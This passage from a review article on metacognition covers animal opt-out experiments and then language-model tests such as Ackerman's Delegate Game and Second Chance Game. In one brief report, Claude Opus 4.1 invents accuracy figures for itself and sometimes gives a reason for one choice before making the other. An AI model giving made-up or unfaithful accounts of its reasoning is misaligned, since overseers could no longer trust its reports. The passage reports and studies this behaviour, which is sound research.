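Smith's team therefore recommended that experimenters stop rewarding animals for opting out. There was some evidence that the reward mattered. Rats had opted out sensibly when it earned them food but not in an experiment where it earned nothing. Similarly, six capuchins readily used a middle response between "sparse" and "dense" when it earned a reward, but they hardly used an unrewarded option to skip the same stimuli. Rhesus monkeys, however, skipped hard displays even when skipping only brought on the next trial. They did so in a 2006 experiment where they had to judge whether a display had more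 or fewer dots than a central number that changed daily.

But removing the reward for opting out does not rule out learned cues. In another simulation, opting out earned no food, and the simulated animal still reproduced the standard results just by avoiding answering after percepts that had often led to errors.

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in animals*, object to the recommendation itself. Someone who can win 100 dollars on a test and gets nothing for declining it should take the test even if they know they don't know the answer. An animal with perfect metacognition would do the same, so a failure to opt out may reflect the payoffs rather than a lack of metacognition. Opting out without a reward can still be worthwhile if errors bring a time-out, as they did in some of Smith's tasks.

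Jozefowiez and colleagues propose a model that works like the calculation above, and they fitted it to data from the real rats. They first had to explain why the rats declined at all, since guessing earned as many pellets on average as declining. They propose that the rats are risk-averse. If each extra pellet is worth less to a rat than the one before, three certain pellets are worth more than an even chance of six. In the best fit, the value of a reward is proportional to the number of pellets raised to the power 0.46. Declining is then worth (3/6)^0.46 = 0.73 times as much as a correct answer, so a rat should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 73 percent.

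This model matched the rate of declining fairly well, but it predicted an advantage on chosen trials at every level of difficulty, while the rats had one only at the hardest. Jozefowiez and colleagues remark that the model looks more metacognitive than the rats. The model establishes that an animal could meet both criteria without monitoring itself, but not that risk aversion drove these rats, because the exponent was chosen to fit how often they declined.

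### When the cue is a memory

Hampton's monkeys decided whether to take the memory test before they saw it, but Jozefowiez and colleagues reply that a memory can play the same role as a stimulus. They treat forgetting as increasing noise, so after a long delay the monkey's impression of the picture may be far from the original.

Their first version of this idea failed. If the cutoffs for opting out stay fixed, enough noise will often push the impression past them on either side, so the animal opts out less. In the worked example with s = 1, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.3 to 1 increases opting out from about 1 to 12 percent, but raising it to 3 reduces opting out to 6 percent. Hampton's monkeys, however, kept opting out more often as the delay grew. Jozefowiez and colleagues fixed the problem by letting the simulated animal sense how long it has waited and learn separate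 payoffs for each delay. The revised model produced both signs of metacognition.

The monkeys had only 100 trials with the new delays, which could be too few to learn the payoff of each. Jozefowiez and colleagues answer that the monkeys could have generalized from two delays on which they had already trained extensively. They also point out that one monkey was no more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones in this test. That monkey seems to have relied on the delay alone, so monkeys can evidently learn about delays quickly enough.

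In a 2010 experiment, Washburn and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt a monkey's memory, and the monkey still opted out appropriately. This makes the delay a less likely explanation. Subias and colleagues conclude that external cues cannot explain the monkey's behavior, though only one monkey took part. The monkey could still have learned to respond to a faint memory. Having an animal decide before the test does not rule this out either.

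### Withholding feedback

The value models all assume that the animal learns what reward each response brings. Smith's team tried to prevent this learning in a 2006 experiment. A monkey judged whether boxes of dots were sparse or dense, and received all its rewards and time-outs in scrambled order at the end of a block of trials. After this training, it moved to new discriminations for which it had never received immediate feedback. In the worked example, scrambled feedback would keep the animal from learning when to opt out. If it credited every percept with the average reward of the block, it would learn the same value for all of them and opt out either always or never.

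The monkey still skipped selectively, but it skipped equally often at level 12 of the density scale, where it got 92 percent of its attempts right, and at level 20, where it got only 22 percent right. An animal that had learned from its rewards would have skipped level 20 far more often. The correct boundary was at level 21, but this monkey behaved as if the boundary were near level 16 and it was unsure about boxes close to that level. When Smith's team fitted their avoidance model to these data, the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for the simulated animal.

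These results came from a single monkey. Smith's team also conceded that an associative model might fit if the monkey had remembered the rewards for dense boxes better than the rewards for sparse ones, although they saw no reason why it should have.

In a later, larger test, *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues gave monkeys and people delayed and reordered feedback as they moved to new tasks. Both species still declined the hardest trials. The researchers suggest that the monkeys' choices to decline could reflect a higher-level process that monitors decisions, though not necessarily full self-awareness.

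Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, responded that a simple reinforcement learning model, which stores a value for each stimulus-response pair and updates it with experience, can also account for these results. The response-strength model shows one way this could work without feedback on hard trials. If an animal has learned the easy stimuli with immediate feedback, its tendency to give either answer weakens towards the middle of the range, where opting out becomes the strongest response.

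Deferred feedback therefore rules out a learned aversion to particular hard stimuli, but not weak generalization from easy ones. Generalization alone explains the misplaced boundary in the 2006 experiment poorly, because responses should then be weakest in the middle of the range, unless the monkey generalized further from one end than from the other.

### Transfer to new tasks

An animal cannot have learned which stimuli are risky if it has never seen them. Washburn, Smith and Shields relied on this in 2006 when they gave rhesus monkeys a long series of problems, each with two new shapes and six trials. On each trial, a monkey could pick a shape or make an uncertainty response, which brought a hint. The monkeys asked for hints more often on the first trial of each problem, when they could not know the answer, than on the later ones.

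This rules out past experience with the particular shapes as an explanation. But the monkeys could see that the shapes were new, and over many problems they could have learned to ask for a hint whenever they saw new shapes. Jozefowiez and colleagues instead think their model can account for transfer whenever the old and new tasks involve the same kind of stimulus, or kinds similar enough for the animal to generalize between them.

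They admit that it may not explain why some monkeys carried their betting over from perceptual tasks to a memory task, because judging what is on a screen and recalling a picture have little in common. Smith's team found a weakness in that experiment as well. The monkeys had learned the memory task with feedback before they could bet on it, so they could have learned which kinds of memory trial they tended to get wrong. The low bet also guaranteed a reward, which made it attractive in itself.

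Jozefowiez and colleagues think a failure of their model would show only that this model was wrong, not prove metacognition, since a better model might succeed. They compare inferring metacognition from such a failure to arguing that gaps in evolutionary theory prove intelligent design. They want a model of how metacognition works that predicts the data better than its rivals, and they wrote in 2009 that no such model existed.

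### Adding a second task

Another way to tell opting out from an ordinary learned response is to see what interferes with it. People have fewer tip-of-the-tongue experiences while holding something in memory, so some human metacognition seems to need working memory, the capacity to keep information in mind while using it. In 2013, Smith's team tested whether this is also true of macaques. The monkeys judged boxes as sparse or dense, with the option to skip, and on some trials did a second task at the same time. The second task disrupted their skipping far more than their judgments of density.

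This is hard to explain if skipping is just one more learned reaction to a stimulus, like answering "sparse" or "dense". If the second task made perception noisier, it would also make the judgments less accurate. In the worked example, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 would lower forced accuracy at s = 1 from 84 to 75 percent.

A value model can still reproduce the result if the second task makes opting out less attractive. If the value of opting out dropped from 0.6 to 0.5, the animal would never opt out, and its forced accuracy would stay at 84 percent. But the model doesn't explain why a monkey doing a second task would value opting out less. The experiment is good evidence that opting out needs mental resources that simple perceptual judgments do not. It doesn't show what the monkey uses those resources for. The monkey might use them to monitor its own uncertainty or to weigh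 a certain outcome against a risky one.

### Seven hypotheses about monkey memory

Most of these experiments targeted one or two alternatives at a time. Basile and colleagues, a group that included Hampton, tested seven hypotheses together in 2015, using a computerized memory test for rhesus monkeys. One was that the monkeys monitor their memory. The other six were that they

- use their own hesitation or similar behavior as a cue;
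- have learned a fixed response by rote;
- react to a violation of what they expected;
- decline or look for information because no answer attracts them;
- search by habit until they find what they need;
- keep a posture during the delay that preserves the answer.

Posture is a plausible cue because animals in early memory experiments sometimes solved the task by facing the correct door throughout the delay. Basile and colleagues found consistent support for memory monitoring and none for any of the six alternatives. Subias and colleagues describe the result as evidence that monkeys use the strength of a memory as a cue.

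This conclusion is closer to the associative position than it first appears. Jozefowiez and colleagues also believe that the monkey learns to respond to the state of its memory, and they see no real difference between that and responding to a stimulus. Hampton agrees that an animal may learn about a private signal and a light by the same rules. But he considers the source of the private signal special, because a monkey that can respond to its own memory can behave sensibly when no public cue is available.

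A monkey that declines a test because its memory is weak is showing metacognition, however it learned to do so. The value models seriously challenge that interpretation when the cue is outside the animal, such as the pitch of a tone, or in its visible behavior. When the cue is the strength of a memory, the two sides largely agree on what the monkey does but disagree on whether to call it metacognition.

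### Being in doubt and knowing it

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has a different objection, that an animal can act on its mental states without having any thoughts about them. He set it out in 2008 and later developed it with co-authors. The objection does not rely on conditioning, and in 2012 he and Brendan Ritchie accepted that conditioned responses to stimuli cannot explain the animal evidence as a whole.

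According to Subias and colleagues, Carruthers and Williams propose that an animal in an opt-out test judges how risky each option is. This is a judgment about the world, like judging that a branch may not hold. Uncertainty may also make the animal anxious, and it opts out because it dislikes the feeling. In the tube task, not knowing where the food is may make an ape curious, so it looks. None of this requires the animal to represent that it does not know.

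The replies to associative learning do not answer this objection. A monkey with deferred feedback could still feel anxious near its own boundary between sparse and dense, and the anxiety could carry over to a new task. A demanding second task might also interfere with weighing risks. Josef Perner argues more generally that behavior can show that an animal is uncertain, but it's much harder to show that the animal knows it is uncertain.

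Some researchers respond by distinguishing two kinds of metacognition. Declarative metacognition involves concepts, such as the thought "I do not know this", and Carruthers and Perner use the term "metacognition" in this sense. Procedural metacognition involves only feelings, such as a feeling of knowing or of uncertainty, that guide what the animal does. Carruthers questions whether the procedural kind counts as metacognition. Much of this dispute depends on the definition, since an animal that skips a trial because it feels uncertain has procedural metacognition but may lack the declarative kind.

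Ferrigno and colleagues also gave rhesus monkeys a memory test with pictures of high or low contrast, and found that the contrast changed how confident the monkeys were but not how accurate they were. Subias and colleagues count this, together with the studies that impaired monkeys' prefrontal cortex, as support for procedural metacognition. If confidence were simply the memory acting on behavior, it should not change when memory performance stays the same. But the result also shows monkeys relying on a visible feature of the picture, as proponents of the associative explanation would expect.

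### Which explanation is simpler?

Much of the disagreement is about what to believe when both explanations fit. Comparative psychologists have long followed Morgan's canon, C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that one should not explain behavior by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. Jozefowiez and colleagues similarly argue that if a model without metacognition meets the usual criteria, Occam's razor "almost compels" the conclusion that the animals also lack it.

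Smith, Couchman and Beran described the conflict in 2014 as one between two comparative psychologies, and Smith's side can also claim to have the simpler explanation. Associative theorists have suggested different cues for different experiments, including aversion to certain stimuli, slow responses, hesitation and sensitivity to risk. A single capacity to sense uncertainty would cover perception, memory and foraging. People and monkeys also produce nearly identical curves in some opt-out tasks, and people say that they skip trials because they feel unsure. Since the two species have similar brains and a common ancestor, Smith's side finds it simpler to explain the same curve in the same way. *The misbehaviour of a metacognitive monkey* (2015) makes a related case that controlled cognitive processing is the more parsimonious explanation, given primates' brains and flexible social behavior.

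Neither argument is conclusive. Jozefowiez and colleagues argue that a simple model may explain people too, because human feelings of knowing depend partly on whether related information comes to mind, which is itself a cue. There is also evidence against a single capacity. In one study that Subias and colleagues review, monkeys judged themselves more consistently within a task than across perception and memory tasks, so they may have separate capacities for each.

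Counting parameters doesn't help to choose between the models either. Smith and two colleagues compared an avoidance model with a confidence model, in which the animal sets two limits and opts out when its confidence falls between them. Each model has two adjustable parameters. On about 3,000 trials from one macaque, the average error was 1.9 percentage points for the avoidance model and 1.4 for the confidence model. When they fitted the confidence model to the avoidance model's predictions, the two differed by only 0.13 points.

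In the worked example, the learned value of answering after percept x is Φ(|x|), which is also the probability that the answer is right. An animal that opts out when this value is below 0.6 will therefore make the same choice on every trial as one that opts out when it is less than 60 percent sure, so no amount of data from this task could distinguish them.

Smith and his colleagues went too far in concluding that such models should have no influence on the debate. Although a good fit does not show that an animal learned by association, it shows that the curve alone is not enough to establish metacognition. Establishing metacognition requires experiments that distinguish the two explanations by scrambling the feedback or occupying working memory.

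### Recent reviews

By 2024, Subias and colleagues saw a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain how nonhuman primates behave in these tests. They do not claim that any single design rules out every other explanation. They recommend testing the same species in several ways, making animals switch between tasks within a session, and comparing the results with computational models, as Jozefowiez and colleagues had asked.

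Hampton (2019) holds that monkeys use both signals that an observer could detect and signals that only the monkey can. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, monkeys did not normally use their own reaction times to judge their confidence, but they began to when the researchers disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Subias and colleagues think the monkeys fell back on an observable cue because they could no longer introspect. If so, finding that an animal can use a cue does not mean that it usually does.

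People also use such cues, including slow responses and hesitant hand movements. Subias and colleagues therefore question whether researchers should dismiss metacognition in an animal whenever an external cue plays a part. Allritz and colleagues observed that three chimpanzees' hands wavered more between the options on a touchscreen when the problem was harder. They argue that an ape that noticed its own wavering and skipped the problem might be using metacognition. Hampton would call the wavering a public cue and would not count it as introspection. The experiment gave the chimpanzees no option to skip, so it could not show whether they would have done so.

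## Opt-out tests given to language models

Christopher Ackerman turned the opt-out task for animals into a game for language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (September 2025), which he presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. He judged the models by their choices rather than by what they said about themselves.

### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, a model is given a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a simulated teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt contains a record of 50 earlier questions, which shows the model's answers without marking them right or wrong. For the teammate, it shows whether each answer was right but not the answer itself. The model can therefore estimate how good the teammate is, but it has to judge its own chance of being right without feedback.

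Ackerman tested 17 models, the newest of which, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025. He used 447 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 short factual questions from another benchmark, SimpleQA. To separate the effect of subject from that of format, he also made a short-answer version of the science questions and a multiple-choice version of the factual ones, for a total of four question sets.

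Every model first took all the questions as an ordinary test. The average score was 48 percent on the multiple-choice sets and about 23 percent on the short-answer sets. This baseline test serves the same purpose as forced trials in animal research, with one advantage, which is that Ackerman had an answer even for the questions that a model later delegated. However, when models chose to answer in the game, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30 percent of the time.

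### Removing visible difficulty

A model may delegate the questions it got wrong only because they look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for several surface features when measuring the link between correctness and delegation. These included the subject, the answer type, human difficulty ratings for the science questions, the length of the question and its share of non-alphabetic characters. For models that return token probabilities, he also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly, and controlled for that estimate.

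The resulting measure is a partial correlation. With a single surface feature f, the partial correlation between the decision to answer (d) and baseline correctness (c) is

r(d, c | f) = [r(d, c) − r(d, f) × r(c, f)] / √[(1 − r(d, f)²) × (1 − r(c, f)²)].

Suppose a question's apparent ease correlates 0.5 with the decision to answer and 0.4 with being right. These two links alone would produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 between answering and being right. If the observed correlation is 0.35, the partial correlation controlling for apparent ease is 0.15 / √(0.75 × 0.84) = 0.19.

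Many models had a partial correlation significantly above zero, but the highest on any question set was only about 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. Neither the subject nor the format made a significant difference. This is odd from a human point of view, since people seem to know immediately whether they remember a fact.

A correlation of 0.3 between a model's decisions to answer and its correctness is stronger than it looks, because even a model that used its confidence perfectly could not reach 1. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 30 percent chance on each of another 50, and can tell the two groups apart. It answers the first group and gets 35 right, and it delegates the second, where it would have got 15 right. The correlation is then (35 × 35 − 15 × 15) / (50 × 50) = 0.40. The limit depends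 on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this by the AUROC, which is here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. In this example it is 0.70. In the real baseline tests, the probability that models gave to their answers had an AUROC between 0.5, which is chance, and 0.75.

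Ackerman's other measure avoids this problem by comparing the decision with the model's uncertainty instead of its correctness. He took the probabilities that the model had given to the answer options in the baseline test and calculated their entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

which is high when the probability is spread evenly. A model that gives one option 97 percent and the other three 1 percent each has an entropy of 0.24 bits, while one that gives all four options 25 percent has an entropy of 2 bits.

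After Ackerman controlled for surface features, most of the models for which he had probabilities delegated more when their entropy had been higher, on both multiple-choice sets. The partial correlation was close to 0.5 for the best model. A model cannot use these probabilities while deciding, because the last step of its computation produces them. Ackerman suggests that the decision depends on some earlier internal signal related to them.

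### Misleading cues and reluctance to delegate

A model that delegates well should make the team more accurate than either player alone. If the imaginary model above has a teammate with a 50 percent chance of being right on each question, the team gets 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 60 percent right, while each player alone would get 50 percent. Of all the models Ackerman tested, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a team that beat its better player on any question set. That team gained 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams did substantially worse than their better player.

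Misleading cues explain part of this failure. Ackerman found that nearly 30 percent of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation were misleading, in that models delegated more on questions with the feature even though they were better at answering them. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions that asked for a number, despite above-average baseline scores on them. Together, surface features often predicted the decision to delegate at least as well as baseline correctness or entropy did.

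Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but a few were very reluctant to delegate even when the teammate's record was perfect. The four OpenAI models leaned significantly towards answering in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and GPT-5 had the strongest bias. Grok 3 instead delegated too much. Ackerman suspects that these biases come from the companies' later stages of training, which shape a model's manner as well as its skills. A model with such a bias may still have a usable sense of its own uncertainty, just as cautious and bold people may be equally good at knowing when they are guessing.

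Ackerman also tried a version of the Delegate Game without the teammate. The model could pass or answer, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. The results were broadly similar, but the model's decisions followed its estimate of how hard the question would be for people more closely than in the Delegate Game. He had added the teammate partly to discourage this, since a teammate with a different record makes it less useful for the model to guess how confident it ought to be.

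### Deciding without an answer on offer

In the standard game, the model can either answer or delegate at the same step, which allows response competition. The model gives a score to each possible next token and outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose the token for delegating always scores 2. On an easy question, the right answer letter scores 5, so the model answers. On a hard question, all four letters score about 1, so it delegates. The model would then delegate more often as the entropy of its answers rose, without assessing its own uncertainty.

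Ackerman addressed this with a decision-only version. The model first sees the question and outputs a single token meaning either "answer" or "delegate". If it chooses to answer, it sees the question again and gives its answer. The first prompt no longer permits the answer letters as replies, so the model cannot delegate merely because each letter has a low probability. Ackerman ran this version on some of the models that had done well in the standard game. Their decisions generally still followed baseline entropy, but less closely, so response competition may account for some of the original effect. Ackerman also thinks the awkward instructions may have confused the models.

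Hampton's 2001 experiment with monkeys removed response competition in a similar way, by asking for the decision before the test. But his monkeys had not yet seen the test pictures, while the models had been given the whole question, including any answer options. Rival answers could still compete inside the model's activations before it chose its token. The outcome of that competition would then have to influence a choice between two tokens unrelated to the answers. If it did, it is hard to say how response competition would differ from a crude form of self-monitoring.

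### The Second Chance Game

A model may be able to tell that it can answer a question correctly without being able to predict its answer. Ackerman used the Second Chance Game to test whether models can also make that prediction. He gives the model a question from its baseline test and tells it that its previous answer was wrong, whether or not that is true, without showing it that answer. The model has to give a different answer, so it needs some way of working out what it would have said.

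Models often change their answers when the wording of a prompt changes, so a raw count of changes would be misleading. In a neutral version, Ackerman told the model that its response had been "lost in transmission" and asked it to choose again. His measure is

lift = (change rate in the game − change rate in the neutral version) / (1 − change rate in the neutral version).

If a model changes 20 percent of its answers in the neutral version and 50 percent in the game, its lift is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. A model that always avoided its old answer would score 1, and the best models scored about 0.5.

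A model could raise its change rate more easily by picking at random, picking an option it considers implausible, or adding noise to its decision than by anticipating its own answer. Random picking would give only chance accuracy on the questions the model originally got wrong, and nearly all models did better than that. A model that avoided plausible answers would rarely switch to the option it had ranked second in the baseline test. Added noise would raise the entropy of its answers.

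*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier interim report on the same experiments, gives figures for four models. A model that switched at random among the three remaining options would pick its former second choice a third of the time.

| Model | Switches to its second choice, science | Switches to its second choice, factual | Change in entropy, science | Change in entropy, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
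| GPT-4o | 44% | 73% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 71% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 61% | +0.19 | +0.30 |
| Grok 3 | 71% | 61% | +0.10 | +0.18 |

All four favored their second choice, as a model would if it set aside its first answer and took the next best. But entropy rose for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, so they may have succeeded by adding noise. The final analysis covered 12 models and modes. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 had results on both question sets that none of the three strategies could explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning switched off, had such results only on the science questions. GPT-4.1 had not stood out at delegating, and Ackerman concludes that anticipating an answer and judging one's confidence are separate skills.

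The successful models changed their answers more often when their baseline entropy had been high, whereas a person who recalls an answer and avoids it would have the least trouble avoiding one they were sure of. Ackerman's three strategies also do not cover the possibility that a model told it was wrong avoids whichever answer most models would be likely to give, which requires knowledge of the question rather than of itself. To rule this out, one would need to check whether the model avoids its own earlier answers better than it avoids those of other models.

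### Perceptual tasks for artificial systems

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, used a task closer to the tones and patterns usually shown to animals than to trivia questions. They tested deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards, and vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The systems had to tell apart two stimuli that were sometimes very similar. Correct choices earned a reward and errors brought a penalty, but the systems could also decline to choose. Voudouris and colleagues measured how the rate of declining changed with the similarity of the stimuli and found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their uncertainty. Their published summary gives no figures for either kind of system.

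This design has the same weakness as the original dolphin experiment, because the difficulty of each trial is apparent from the stimulus itself. The problem is especially clear for the reinforcement learning agents, which are designed to learn which response brings the most reward. If such an agent declines more often near the boundary, it is an example of the value models that skeptics proposed for animals, and researchers would need other tests to show that it was doing anything more.

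Vision-language models can also take an opt-out test without being trained on rewards. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models to name the object inside a red box. The models chose from four answers, and one version of the test added a fifth, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". As the fog thickened, accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of about 12 to 16 meters. Abstention with this option reached its own halfway point in slightly thinner fog, at visibilities 1.15 to 1.6 times as great.

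A model could choose the fog option without any sense of doubt, because the fog is visible and the option names it. It would only have to classify the picture as foggy, as it would classify another picture as one of a bus. When Fauzan and Surya replaced the option with a plain "I don't know", one model began to abstain only after visibility had dropped well below the point where its accuracy collapsed. The models' confidence also did not fall with their accuracy. At a visibility of about 2 meters, four of the five models were guessing, yet on average they gave their chosen answer a probability of 0.68 to 0.84. These models cannot have decided whether to abstain simply by reading out their log-probability confidence, the confidence implied by the probability of the answer token.

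### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Delegate Game or the Second Chance Game on models released in 2026, so the evidence that newer models do better goes only to August 2025. Several related studies include later models, but each changes the task in an important way.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 contracts to solve programming problems. A model earned one dollar for solving a problem and lost one dollar for failing. If p is the chance of success, a contract is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so a model maximizing its average return should accept whenever p is above one half. Each model saw nine contracts in a row, chosen so that it could solve about half of them, and learned the result of every one it accepted.

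All the models overestimated their chances, and many accepted too many contracts as a result. Some learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its acceptance rate to about half of the contracts and began to make money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost none. Barkan and colleagues also asked for a stated probability of success with each decision and found that the decisions were roughly rational given those probabilities. This agreement could arise because the stated probability influenced the decision or because both had a common cause. Sonnet 3.5's stated probability fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute the gap to risk aversion, so the stated probability was at most one influence on its decisions.

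*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) comes closest to an opt-out test of 2026 models. Cacioli gave 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 524 questions. After most questions, the model could keep or withdraw its answer. Eight models withdrew wrong answers clearly more often than right ones. The difference in withdrawal rates was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 39 percentage points, and was 28 points for GPT-5.4. Five other models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept nearly all their answers. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90 percent of its answers, although nearly all of them were right.

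The choice to keep or withdraw had no effect on the score, so it resembles a self-report more than a bet. On 72 further questions, the choice came before the answer and did affect the score. A correct direct answer earned full credit, an answer with a hint at most half, and declining a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6 percent of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their accuracy without using it to regulate their behavior. But the scoring could also explain their choices. Since an answer with a hint earned at most half credit, a model should answer directly whenever it has a better than even chance of being right. Sonnet 4.6 earned 91 percent of the available credit, so asking for a hint could have helped it on only a few questions. Jozefowiez and colleagues raised the same objection about animals that fail to opt out when opting out earns little.

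*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models with a different game. The model plays a character in a room where people move objects between containers. Sometimes the character leaves while others stay, so its information may be out of date. It can give up half a point to ask a teammate what a container holds before giving an answer worth one point. When models had to respond immediately, none did notably better than chance at asking only when their character might not know the contents, although the most recent models matched people at judging what other characters knew. When models could write out their reasoning first, several recent ones did as well as people.

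This failure does not contradict the results of the Delegate Game, which tests whether the model can judge what it actually knows. Here, the character's ignorance follows from the story, so a careful reader could work it out without access to the model. The benefit of written reasoning is more relevant to self-reports, because the model can draw on a line such as "I left the room, so I may be wrong" when it makes its choice. But writing also gives the model more computation, so the improvement alone does not establish that such statements caused the better choices.

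The most recent of these studies, *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026), asked 33 vision-language models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task. Kim and Moon then calculated how well a team would do if each model handed over the kinds of task it expected to do worst on. For the 26 open models in this analysis, the result was barely better than handing over tasks at random. The models were never given the choice to opt out of a task, so they might have delegated better than their predictions suggest.

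### What a successful opt-out leaves open

The Delegate Game gives fairly good, though correlational, evidence that some models' choices depend on their own uncertainty. Ackerman measured the uncertainty in one run and the decision in another, and some feature of the questions that he did not list could have influenced both. The most serious candidate is difficulty that all models share. According to *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a model's estimate of how hard a question is predicts another model's performance about as well as its own. That finding concerns stated estimates, but delegation could work in the same way, and Ackerman did not control for other models' accuracy on each question. A more direct test would be to change the internal signal and see whether the choice changes too, as Kumaran and colleagues have done with abstention.

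Even if such tests confirm that an internal signal drives delegation, the Delegate Game has the same limit as the animal experiments. The token for delegating is itself the choice, so researchers have no separate report to vary, and the game cannot show whether self-reports control choices. A model that delegates well without first stating its confidence might delegate differently after writing "I am sure of this one".

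A model that can delegate sensibly with a single token does not need a self-report to do so, even if on another occasion it says "I am unsure" first. Agreement between a model's words and its choices is therefore not enough to show that the words influenced the choices. That would take evidence that the words have an effect beyond that of the signal the model already uses.

Ackerman also asked the models, in separate prompts, how sure they were that they would get each question right. Their stated confidence tended to follow surface features more closely, and baseline entropy less closely, than their decisions in the Delegate Game did. This suggests that the models' stated confidence and decisions drew on partly different information.

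Some models also explained their decisions without being asked. Ackerman normally told them to reply with a single letter, but when he left out that instruction, Claude Opus 4.1 often gave its reasons first. It estimated its teammate's accuracy at 36 or 38 percent, close to the true 40 percent. The prompt had never told it how many of its own answers were right, so it made up a figure. It concluded that it should delegate in one reply, where it put its own accuracy at 22 percent, and that it should answer in another, where it used 64 percent. Grok 3 explained that it was passing a question "as a test" to a teammate who had got 5 out of 50 right.

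The invented scores may have influenced Opus 4.1's decisions, since they were already in the context when it chose. Or Opus 4.1 may have already been inclined toward a particular decision and produced a score to match. Ackerman could not tell which explanation was correct. In some replies, though, Opus 4.1 gave a reason for one option and then chose the other, so the stated reason cannot have determined the choice.

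## Transfer tests and cue controls in language models

A language model that abstains on the right questions may be following a learned cue, as an animal may when it skips hard trials. Three kinds of cue from the animal experiments have close counterparts in models. Models also have a fourth kind that animals lack, because models learned from text in which people write about what they do and don't know.

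| Cue in animals | Counterpart in a language model | How researchers control for it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental cues, such as a pitch or a long delay | The difficulty, topic and format of the question | Statistical controls for surface features, as in the Delegate Game, or classifiers that see only the input |
| Behavioral cues, such as hesitation | The model's own earlier text, such as a hedged answer | Scoring only the first token of the reply, or asking in a separate conversation |
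| Response competition | The answer and "I don't know" competing as next tokens | Asking for the decision before the answer |
| No equivalent | Human writing about uncertainty in the training data | Random labels, invented facts or internal states that the experimenter creates |

People rarely write that they have forgotten the capital of France, but they often admit to not knowing an obscure date. A model that has learned this pattern can report sensibly on its own knowledge just by repeating what a person would probably write about the same question.

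### Labels that the input gives away

In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues adapted biofeedback, in which people learn to regulate a signal from their own body by watching a readout of it. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on first-person sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical. They reduced the model's activations on each sentence to a single number and used it to label the sentence "high" or "low". In a fresh run, they showed the model some of the labeled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Its accuracy was well above chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

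They computed the number in two ways. First, they trained a linear classifier to tell ethical from unethical sentences by their activations, and measured how far each sentence's activations lay along the classifier's direction. Second, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most and needs no ethical labels.

Shashwat Singh, Tal Linzen and Shauli Ravfogel object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model may not have needed to read its own activations. The labels come from activations that the sentence itself produces, so they can reflect what the sentence says. If "high" mostly means "unethical", the model can work this out from the examples and then judge the new sentence as any reader would.

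To test this, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The new classifier still had a definite direction and labeled every sentence high or low, but the labels no longer matched anything in the sentence's meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label. The larger Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model from Alibaba gave similar results.

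For the labels from principal component analysis, Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that used only the input. Each classifier received the average of the sentence's token embeddings, which are the numbers that represent each token before the model processes it in context. Averaging removed the word order. The classifiers still predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

Random relabeling is a demanding test, because the model may be able to report some directions in its activations but not an arbitrary one, just as people can often feel their heartbeat but not the level of sodium in their blood. The drop in accuracy shows that the original result did not require access to the activations. The model may still have such access, a possibility that Singh and colleagues also leave open.

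Singh and colleagues applied the input-only method to a second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), about conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and its prompt. For example, a prompt may include the false statement that George Auriol worked in London, when the correct answer is Paris. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's activations, sorted the scores into three groups and asked the model to predict the group after seeing 30 examples. Singh and colleagues gave their classifiers only the embeddings of two names, without a surrounding sentence or any sign of a conflict. The table shows accuracy on a test set where guessing would score 33 percent.

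| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
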